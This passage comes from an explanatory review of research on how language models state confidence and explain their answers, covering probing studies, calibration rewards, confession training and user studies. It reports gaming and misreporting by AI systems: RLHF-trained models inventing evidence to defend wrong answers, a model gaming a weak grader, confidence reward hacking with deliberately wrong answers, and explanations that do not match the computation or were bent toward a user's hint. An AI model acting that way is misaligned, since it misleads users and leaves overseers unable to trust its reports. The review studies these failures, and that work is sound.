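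This is good evidence that Gemma assesses its answer before it reaches the request for a rating, but weaker evidence that the stored assessment determines most of the rating, since each intervention at the line break had only a partial effect. With the longer prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the signal can travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues regard retrieval as the main route, but not the only one. Their prompt also opens by announcing a question and an answer that the model gave earlier, which may suggest that an assessment will follow, so the experiments don't show that models rate every answer they give in ordinary conversation.

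The stored signal also contains information beyond token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and adding the line-break activations explained another 38%. Even with this extra information, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well (an AUROC of 0.71) than the average token probability did (0.75).

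The 38% may also include information that Gemma doesn't use. It comes from layer 40, well after the layers where interventions at the line break worked best. Probes also found traces of confidence at tokens where steering had no effect.

The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Gemma on mathematics problems. On multiple-choice questions, the swap effect was not statistically significant. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, noising the line break had no effect, probably because the model had spread the same information across its reasoning trace.

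### What the model could have reported

A model can use a stored signal and still be overconfident, either because the signal is poor or because the model uses it poorly. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered each question 50 times, which gave its success rate. One probe predicted that rate from activations recorded before the model began to answer. Another predicted the model's stated confidence.

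In Qwen, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate, so the activations contained a good estimate of the model's chances. But the two probes relied on almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). After Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions most useful for predicting accuracy, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power.

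How unrelated the accuracy and confidence signals look depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted average activations for low values from those for high values, the similarity between the two directions reached 0.26. It fell to −0.63 when the prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination". But that prompt asked for the rating first, so the model had not yet written any reasoning when it gave its rating. The upcoming task of solving the problem, or just the different wording, is a likelier cause.

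Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy signal to correct the models' stated confidence. For each question, they used the first probe to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly, then calculated the steering strength that should make the model state roughly that figure. On mathematics problems, the expected calibration error fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral, from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen, and from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama.

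These results support the claim that the models could have stated better confidence figures than they did. They give less reason to use the method in a product, because a developer who has the probe's estimate could show it to the user without steering the model. The probe also needs training on questions with known answers, and a correction fitted to one set of questions can fail on another, as Moon found.

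### Circuits that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its confidence when it is wrong. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which each have about 3 billion parameters. After a model gave a wrong answer, they replaced it in the transcript with the correct one and compared the model's confidence in the two. In some cases, confidence was much lower with the correct answer. They traced this drop to a circuit (a set of components and the connections between them), mostly in the middle and late layers.

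The circuit is small. Keeping only the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, preserved roughly 70% or more of the confidence signal, and removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of it.

A control experiment with Qwen suggests why replacing the model's answer with the correct one lowers its confidence. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had wrongly answered "architect". The researchers replaced its answer with the correct one, "politician", with plausible errors such as "priest", and with absurd answers such as "board game". Across many questions, these substitutions lowered the internal measure of confidence by 8.5, 7.7 and 8.7 points respectively. The circuit therefore seems to respond to whether the answer is the model's own and hardly at all to whether it is true.

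Weakening the circuit improved calibration, but not always in a useful way. For Llama on questions from PopQA, overwriting the ten most important components with average values cut the calibration error from 0.570 to 0.018. Gentler steering left a larger error, 0.063, but gave a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). Since the answers were the same, the overwriting must have removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction applied to the model's confidence figures, cut the calibration error to 0.008 without changing the model's internals, so the interventions are useful mainly as evidence of what causes the overconfidence.

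Zhao and colleagues also selected cases where the correct answer lowered confidence. When it raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different. The circuit may explain one kind of overconfident error but not overconfidence in general.

### Whether the three accounts fit together

All three sets of findings can be true, partly because the studies asked for confidence at different times. Miao and Ungar asked how confident the model was that it could solve a problem, before it had given an answer. The assessment that Kumaran and colleagues found is of a finished answer, so it could not exist yet.

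The studies also derived their steering directions differently. Kumaran and colleagues compared answers to different questions, while Miao and Ungar compared different instructions for the same question, including a note telling the model that it was "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities. Miao and Ungar's direction may therefore partly represent the model following an instruction about how confident to sound.

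The harder conflict is between the other two studies, in which the model gave its confidence after the answer. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored signal as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, while Zhao and colleagues found a circuit that is largely insensitive to whether the answer is true. Both descriptions could hold if a model in effect compares the answer with the one it would give. When the model has accurate information about the subject, the comparison helps identify errors. But if it would wrongly call Feilden an architect, the comparison would rate "politician" as poorly as "priest". Zhao and colleagues selected only questions that the model got wrong, so they could not have seen the comparison working well.

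A model might also store a useful assessment and then inflate it when producing the figure. The location of the circuit that Zhao and colleagues found is consistent with this, since it is at the last token of the prompt, where Gemma appears to retrieve its stored signal. But none of the three studies tested this, and their models ranged from 3 to 27 billion parameters. Applying all the methods to one model, with the same questions, would be a better test. It is also unclear whether the strongest current models work the same way, or whether the findings extend to long answers with many claims.

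In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, that affects whether the model answers at all. They looked for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. "Can't answer" features were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because it did not recognise the name. When the researchers activated its "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport.

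This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one by other people. Its features for familiar names were active, although more weakly than for the basketball player Michael Jordan, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer.

### Explanations that don't match the computation

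In the same work at Anthropic, a model's explanation clearly differed from the computation behind its answer. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced how it produced 95. It combined one path that estimated the size of the sum with another that used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

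The explanation describes a correct method and would convince most readers, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. Training adjusted its internal numbers until its sums were correct, while it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, so its explanations need not match the method it uses.

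In another case, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. It was asked to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply the result by 5, and the user had suggested that the answer was 4. The model could not calculate the cosine directly. Its internals showed that it divided 4 by 5 and then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the user suggested a different answer, the model changed its reasoning to match. For an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the model's internals did match its written steps.

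These are single cases from one small model, and the tracing method captures only part of the model's computation. The researchers also chose to present cases in which the method had worked. The cases show that a mismatch can occur, but not how often.

Later work has tried to detect such mismatches automatically. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on how a model's activations change as it writes a reasoning trace. Across five datasets with traces labelled faithful or unfaithful, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1, compared with about 0.65 for the best existing methods and 0.5 for guessing. Activations therefore contain some information about whether a trace is faithful, but the classifier is wrong about a quarter of the time and can't be more reliable than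 the labels it learned from.

### Whether models can observe their own states

The addition case shows a failure of introspection, but a model might still have some access to its own states. To test this, researchers need to know a model's internal state before they ask about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) put a known concept into a model's activations and then asked the model whether it detected anything.

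Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would produce a different report. The model must not work out the state by reading its own earlier output. The report must also come from some internal recognition of the state. If researchers stimulate the concept "love" and the model completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", the stimulation may only have made the model more likely to produce that word. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition.

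To isolate a concept, Lindsey recorded the model's activations for the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the result to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the concept correctly, and reported the injection before writing the word.

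Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey chose the layer and strength of injection that worked best, so 20% is close to a best case.

Two controls address simpler explanations. Injections did not increase the model's yes answers to unrelated questions, which suggests they did not simply make it more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey also tested whether the model said yes only because that was the easiest way to mention the injected concept. With a prompt that let the model talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%.

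An injected concept can affect the model's words even when the model doesn't report it. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model for its reasons. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, and Claude then described it as an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude's account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier activations and not just on the text. Its claim that it had intended the word was false, because Lindsey had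 inserted the word both times.

Later studies raise doubts about how much models can report beyond the fact that something is unusual. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment with open models and found that the models could detect an anomaly but often made up an answer about which concept had been injected. This matters for explanations because a user who asks why the assistant said "yes" to the two tablets needs it to identify the cause, which these models did badly.

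A model's report also depends on what it has read about itself. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model reported only 0.3% of the injections, although its activations contained a clear signal of them that weakened in the last layers. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. It also got better at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected. Its earlier denials were therefore poor evidence that it lacked the information.

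Other researchers have tested self-knowledge without changing activations. In an early experiment, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour. In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats or loans, using randomly generated weights for each attribute. Both models could then report the weights with some accuracy, although the training had shown them only choices. Further training on accurate reports improved their descriptions, even for choices they hadn't been trained to make. Reporting these weights is closer to explaining an ordinary decision than noticing an injected concept is, but the study compared the reports with behaviour and didn't trace how the models produced them.

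## What training can and cannot improve

The experiments on model internals suggest that models could report their confidence better than they do, and further training is one way to improve those reports. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This can make stated confidence and reasons better or worse, depending on which replies score highly.

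### How human ratings favour confident answers

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. Its scores then guide the assistant's training.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence affects reward models' scores. They took replies that people had ranked and added a random confidence rating to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of a reply differed only in this rating, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher rating, even if people had rejected the reply. Models trained with RLHF also stated more confidence in their answers than they had before RLHF, with most ratings near the top of the scale.

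Leng and colleagues then retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence ratings on good replies and low ones on bad replies. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this lowered the calibration error of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. However, a reply counted as good if people preferred it, and people do not always prefer a reply because it is true.

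In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how training affects the reasons a model gives. They trained Llama 2 7B to answer two-option questions about long stories and argue for its choice, and they trained another small model to write programs. Thirty-five paid readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

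After training, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, but its accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted also rose. For the stories, it went from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model made for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one based on general user preferences. For programs, it went from 29.6% to 47.9%. The story model became better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators tried.

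A later check casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model did not see the story at all. When they gave the full stories to both the model being trained and the reward model, and switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

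When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the older model or its prompt. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not use human evaluators. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since judges in earlier research had not read whole stories either.

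I think the original figures mostly show what happens when neither the model nor the grader can work out the right answer, so training has little to reward except persuasiveness. This could still happen in practice, for example when raters judge answers to specialist questions, but the study doesn't show how often.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's stated confidence makes no difference to this reward. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* subtracts the Brier score:

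reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. An answer with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. With 100% confidence, it earns 1 or −1.

If the answer's chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p − [(p − q)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (p − q)².

The last term is zero when the model states its true chance, q = p, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The remaining p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose a model can give either an answer with a 60% chance of being right or one with a 30% chance. If it states its confidence correctly, the expected reward is 0.36 for the first answer and 0.09 for the second.

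The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. (ECE is the calibration error, and AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.)

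| Training | Familiar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC as the model trained only on correctness. The trained model's ECE fell on the familiar questions because it got more of them right, even though its confidence had become useless for spotting errors.

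With the combined reward, AUROC was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar questions, but the calibration error was seven times larger on the unfamiliar ones. So the model could tell its better answers from its worse ones about as well on new subjects, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

The combined reward reduced error more than analysing uncertainty did. When the model rewarded only for correctness was asked to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure, its error on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

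The scoring rule used in training must be proper. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests protecting calibration during RLHF by penalising the absolute difference between the outcome and the model's probability for its chosen option. This isn't a proper scoring rule, so the penalty would reward exaggerated probabilities.

Two other methods from 2025 also use proper scoring rules. Rewarding Doubt is a reinforcement-learning method that scores confidence by its logarithm, with a limit on extreme values. ConfTuner trains on examples, using a version of the Brier score with a fixed set of confidence levels. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that both methods treat accuracy as secondary.

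### Why training needs examples of low confidence

Calibration rewards work less well when a model almost never states low confidence. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in three small open models and explain why training often fails to change it. The algorithm learns only from the confidence levels the model states during training, so a model that states 95% on nearly every question gets almost no feedback on how stating 40% would have been rewarded.

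To fix this, they train the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right in 20 of 50 attempts, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. They use equal numbers of examples for each target. The model learns confidence figures from both right and wrong answers, but learns reasoning only from right ones.

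They tested this with Qwen3-8B, which they trained on mathematics problems.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.47 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.52 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.17 | 43.7% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 65.3% | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.31 |
| Examples first, then correctness and Brier score | 67.2% | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.18 |

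Even the best version had an average error of 18 points on unfamiliar tasks. Rewarding Doubt did better on these tasks than the combined reward alone, but not on mathematics. In this comparison, Rewarding Doubt adjusted the confidence of a model that had finished training on correctness.

A preregistered experiment in April 2026 failed because its training data lacked low-confidence examples. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and set confidence targets based on the number of right answers, ranging from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model false answers, Cacioli planned to train it only on questions where its most common answer was right. After training, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, close to chance, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

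The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, so the model learned to state 95% almost every time. Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the new model gave almost every answer either 5% or 95% confidence. It was right on 22% of the answers labelled 5% and on 77% of those labelled 95%, so the labels were useful for finding errors but were not accurate probabilities. Accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training.

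### Scoring a text by what its reader predicts

These methods attach one figure to one answer. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) calibrate longer texts by scoring the predictions of someone who has read them. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets a reader make calibrated predictions about related questions. For example, a doctor who has read a model's note on a patient should be able to give each possible diagnosis a calibrated probability.

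The training has two stages. The researchers took questions with known answers and had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs about the subject of each question. Another model summarised the paragraphs, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the summary would express high confidence in the first and low confidence in the second. The researchers then trained Llama to write such summaries directly.

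In the second stage, Llama writes a paragraph without seeing the question the reader will have to answer. The reader, which can be a program standing in for a person, uses the paragraph to assign a probability to each possible answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. It is −0.51 if that probability is 60% and −2.30 if it is 10%. A paragraph that confidently misleads the reader therefore gets a lower reward than one that leaves the reader unsure.

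Band and colleagues report that, in both human and automated evaluations, the trained model was much better calibrated than versions trained only for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and to writing biographies, a task the model had not been trained on.

The method doesn't require a single confidence figure for a whole text, but its result depends on the reader. If one person takes "fairly sure" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 90%, the same paragraph could be calibrated for only one of them. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method that gives each sentence its own confidence figure and rewards it with a logarithmic score. Their method doesn't need a simulated reader, but it does need a way to judge whether each sentence is true.

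Wang and colleagues also tried replacing numbers with the words "low", "medium" and "high". In their best version, this reduced AUROC on mathematics from 0.86 to 0.80.

### Rewarding explanations that mention the real cause

Researchers have also turned the test of whether an explanation mentions what influenced the answer into a training reward. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) make one change to a question and check whether the model's answer changes. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is added, the model says Jordan wanted to take credit. Its explanation of the second answer should therefore mention "secretly", but should leave the word out if adding it made no difference.

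The model receives a reward of 1 if it mentions a change that affected its answer or doesn't mention one that had no effect, and 0 otherwise. The change affected the answer in half of the training examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would average 0.5. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B using either inserted words or opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" as the change. The correlation between influence and mention started near zero. With inserted words, it rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. With opinions, the reported scores are 0.66 and 0.61, respectively.

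The paper gives the same pair of scores for opinions in a separate experiment, so one pair may be a copying error. In that experiment, the models learned from examples to answer yes or no when asked whether the change had affected their answer. They became fairly good at this, but their explanations still didn't mention the influence. A model may therefore be able to detect an influence without disclosing it, and training on detection alone may not be enough to make it do so.

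The skill carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. Llama showed some transfer, scoring 0.18 on opinions after training only on inserted words. Training it on opinions didn't have the same effect on inserted words, and Qwen didn't show this effect in either direction. Developers would probably need to train separately for each kind of influence they care about, and they can't list them all.

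Cheah and colleagues also looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward. The models didn't copy more of the question to make sure they included the right word, but their explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the change. Shortening an explanation lowers the risk of an unwanted mention but may also remove useful context.

The score could have risen in two other ways without the explanations becoming more honest. The program that detects mentions looks for forms of the inserted word, so an explanation could pass by naming the word only to deny that it mattered. The researchers also used the original model, before training, to label which changes were influential, and the model's decisions could have shifted during training to match those labels. The study didn't measure whether this happened or whether the models' answers became less accurate.

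### Training models to confess

A model can report what is wrong with its answer rather than explain what caused it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model grades the report for honesty, and this grade does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for reporting a fault.

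In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. It reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. If this is a share of all cases, as OpenAI's definition suggests, the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, it would be 22% if the model broke instructions in a fifth of cases. OpenAI attributes most of the unconfessed violations to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

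This limits what a confession could do for the user with the two tablets. It could reveal that the assistant had ignored a request to check a source. It would help less if the assistant sincerely believed something wrong about the pharmacology, and it isn't designed to show that the assistant said "yes" because the question was hopeful.

### Whether models learn honesty or how to pass the test

A model rewarded for a measure of honesty may learn to raise its score without becoming more honest. For example, a model rewarded for calibration can give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking". The combined reward above avoids it, but doubling the weight of the Brier score would encourage it. If a model had a 40% chance of being right, its expected reward would then be 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 for an honest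 attempt and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Their experiments on reading and mathematics questions showed that models learn this trick for some questions when the reward allows it. The researchers also worked out which reward formulas leave no incentive for it, and models trained with those formulas resisted it.

No formula can protect confessions in the same way, because the grader often has no answer key. OpenAI tested this problem by scoring both answers and confessions with a weak grader that the model could fool. The answers' scores from the weak grader rose while their scores from a stronger evaluator fell, so the model had learned to game the weak grader. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing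 a story that will convince a grader.

The models in the study by Wen and colleagues could also fool their grader, but they learned to defend wrong answers. One likely reason for the difference is that those models were rewarded for making an answer look right, while a confession earns the same reward whether the answer was good or bad. That supports grading honesty separately from the answer, but it is less reassuring about explanations that must also persuade people to accept the answer.

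There is some evidence that learned honesty can spread beyond the training task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that models Li and colleagues trained to admit factual mistakes also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. It also warns that confession training changes the same parts of the model that write the answers, which could make the answers worse. Its alternative moves the honest reporting to an add-on that is switched off while the model answers.

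OpenAI describes its experiments as a small-scale proof of concept. The experiments also can't rule out that the model learned to admit only the kinds of fault that a strong evaluator can find, because the researchers had no way to count the faults such an evaluator would miss.

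## Experiments on how users respond to stated confidence

Training a model to state its confidence more accurately helps users only if they understand the statement and act on it. Researchers test this by showing people AI answers with different expressions of confidence. They measure both trust and reliance, which *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes. Trust is an attitude, such as believing that an answer is probably right, while reliance is a choice, such as taking two tablets on the AI's advice without asking a pharmacist.

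### What readers take a confidence level to mean

Organisations define "likely" as different ranges of probability. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% for NATO. Readers also differ. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, gives the example of one person who takes "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Each person may interpret the word consistently, although some studies have found that a person's interpretation also changes with the context.

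Averages hide how differently people interpret the same phrase. In health studies, people put "very likely" at 84% on average and "rare" at 10%, but *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reports wide variation within and between studies. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, found similar disagreement in an online quiz that collected over 150,000 judgements. "Possible" is especially ambiguous. Some people put it near zero and others near 50%, so the average of about 37% describes neither group.

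That average comes from a synthesis of 20 studies. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) used the synthesis as a benchmark for 19 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models ranked 11 expressions in the same order as people did and mostly gave them similar values. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51%. They also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" somewhat higher values than people did.

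How a model defines a word doesn't show how often its answers are right when it uses that word. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested this by collecting the numerical values people give to 115 expressions and using them to turn the hedges in models' answers into numbers. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, these numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but for GPT-4o on school mathematics they did worse than chance. The researchers then gave each expression a new value for each model, based on how often the model's answers containing it were right. That helps a program that reads the answers, but a person would have to learn a different meaning of "likely" for each assistant.

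People often ignore guidelines that translate each probability word into numbers, according to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), although supplying them alongside a text should make readers' interpretations more consistent. One alternative the study tested was to print the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

A percentage gives users an exact number, but they can still disagree about what it measures. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them a mock conversation about a drug's side effects, with "85%" under one of the answers. Some took this as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its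 answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

Each reading would lead the user with the two tablets to do something different. If they take "85%" as the chance that the "yes" is right, they might still call a pharmacist. If they take it as the share of the text that is right, they might assume that the "yes" is right and some detail is wrong. If they take it as proof that the answer was checked, they might do nothing. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but they do show that even a perfectly calibrated figure can mislead a user who takes it for something else.

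### How well users judge answers without a confidence figure

Most answers come with no confidence figure, so users must judge them from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these judgments with the models' own confidence, measured by token probabilities. They used 350 multiple-choice questions each for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, on subjects such as physics and history, and 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o mini.

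In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its usual explanation, but not its confidence. They estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence in two ways. The "calibration gap" is the difference in calibration error. The "discrimination gap" is the difference in AUROC, which measures how well the estimates or the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance.

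| Model and questions | Model's accuracy | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, users' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Both gaps appeared for all three models. Users generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were, and they could barely tell the right ones from the wrong ones. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did no better at this.

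The overestimates partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were unsure far more often than they would be on an ordinary set. A user who expects an assistant to be right 80% of the time may be right about ordinary questions but far too optimistic about these. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap so easily, because AUROC doesn't depend on how high the estimates are overall.

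Warren and colleagues found the same difficulty in an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw a screenshot of one short conversation about a physics problem, snake plant care or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong versions multiplied force by mass to get acceleration, told the user to water the plant every day, or gave a starting dose five times the correct one. Participants rated wrong answers 3.63 on average and right ones 3.78, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

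Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of explanation length in a second experiment, with 179 new participants. The model wrote a long explanation, a short one, or only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People rated answers with longer explanations as more likely to be correct, although the answers were the same. The extra text didn't help them spot errors, as their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

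These explanations came from older models, and the participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check them. An expert might get more from a long explanation. But people often ask an assistant about things they don't know, and a longer explanation then seems to make an answer more convincing without making it easier to judge.

### Whether stated confidence changes what users believe

People respond to expressions of confidence at the start of an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on answers with different opening words. They relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I am sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Small changes in wording had large effects, with "fairly sure" getting 68%, 16 points more than "pretty sure". All the published rates are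 multiples of four points, so each may come from as few as 25 responses, and some of these differences could be due to chance.

The second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues used text that real models had written. The researchers told each model to write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". For all three models, users' estimates rose with each increase in stated confidence. The instruction sometimes changed the content as well. For example, when GPT-3.5 was told to sound unsure about a physics answer, it added a mistaken doubt about which direction two carts were moving. So some of the effect may come from the reasons given and not just from phrases like "not sure".

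The researchers then used the estimates they had already collected to examine what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence. People had seen each question with one of the three levels of wording, regardless of the model's confidence. The researchers kept only the estimates for answers whose wording happened to match that confidence, such as "not sure" when it was low. In this subset, both gaps narrowed for all three models, but users' calibration error was still generally higher than the model's.

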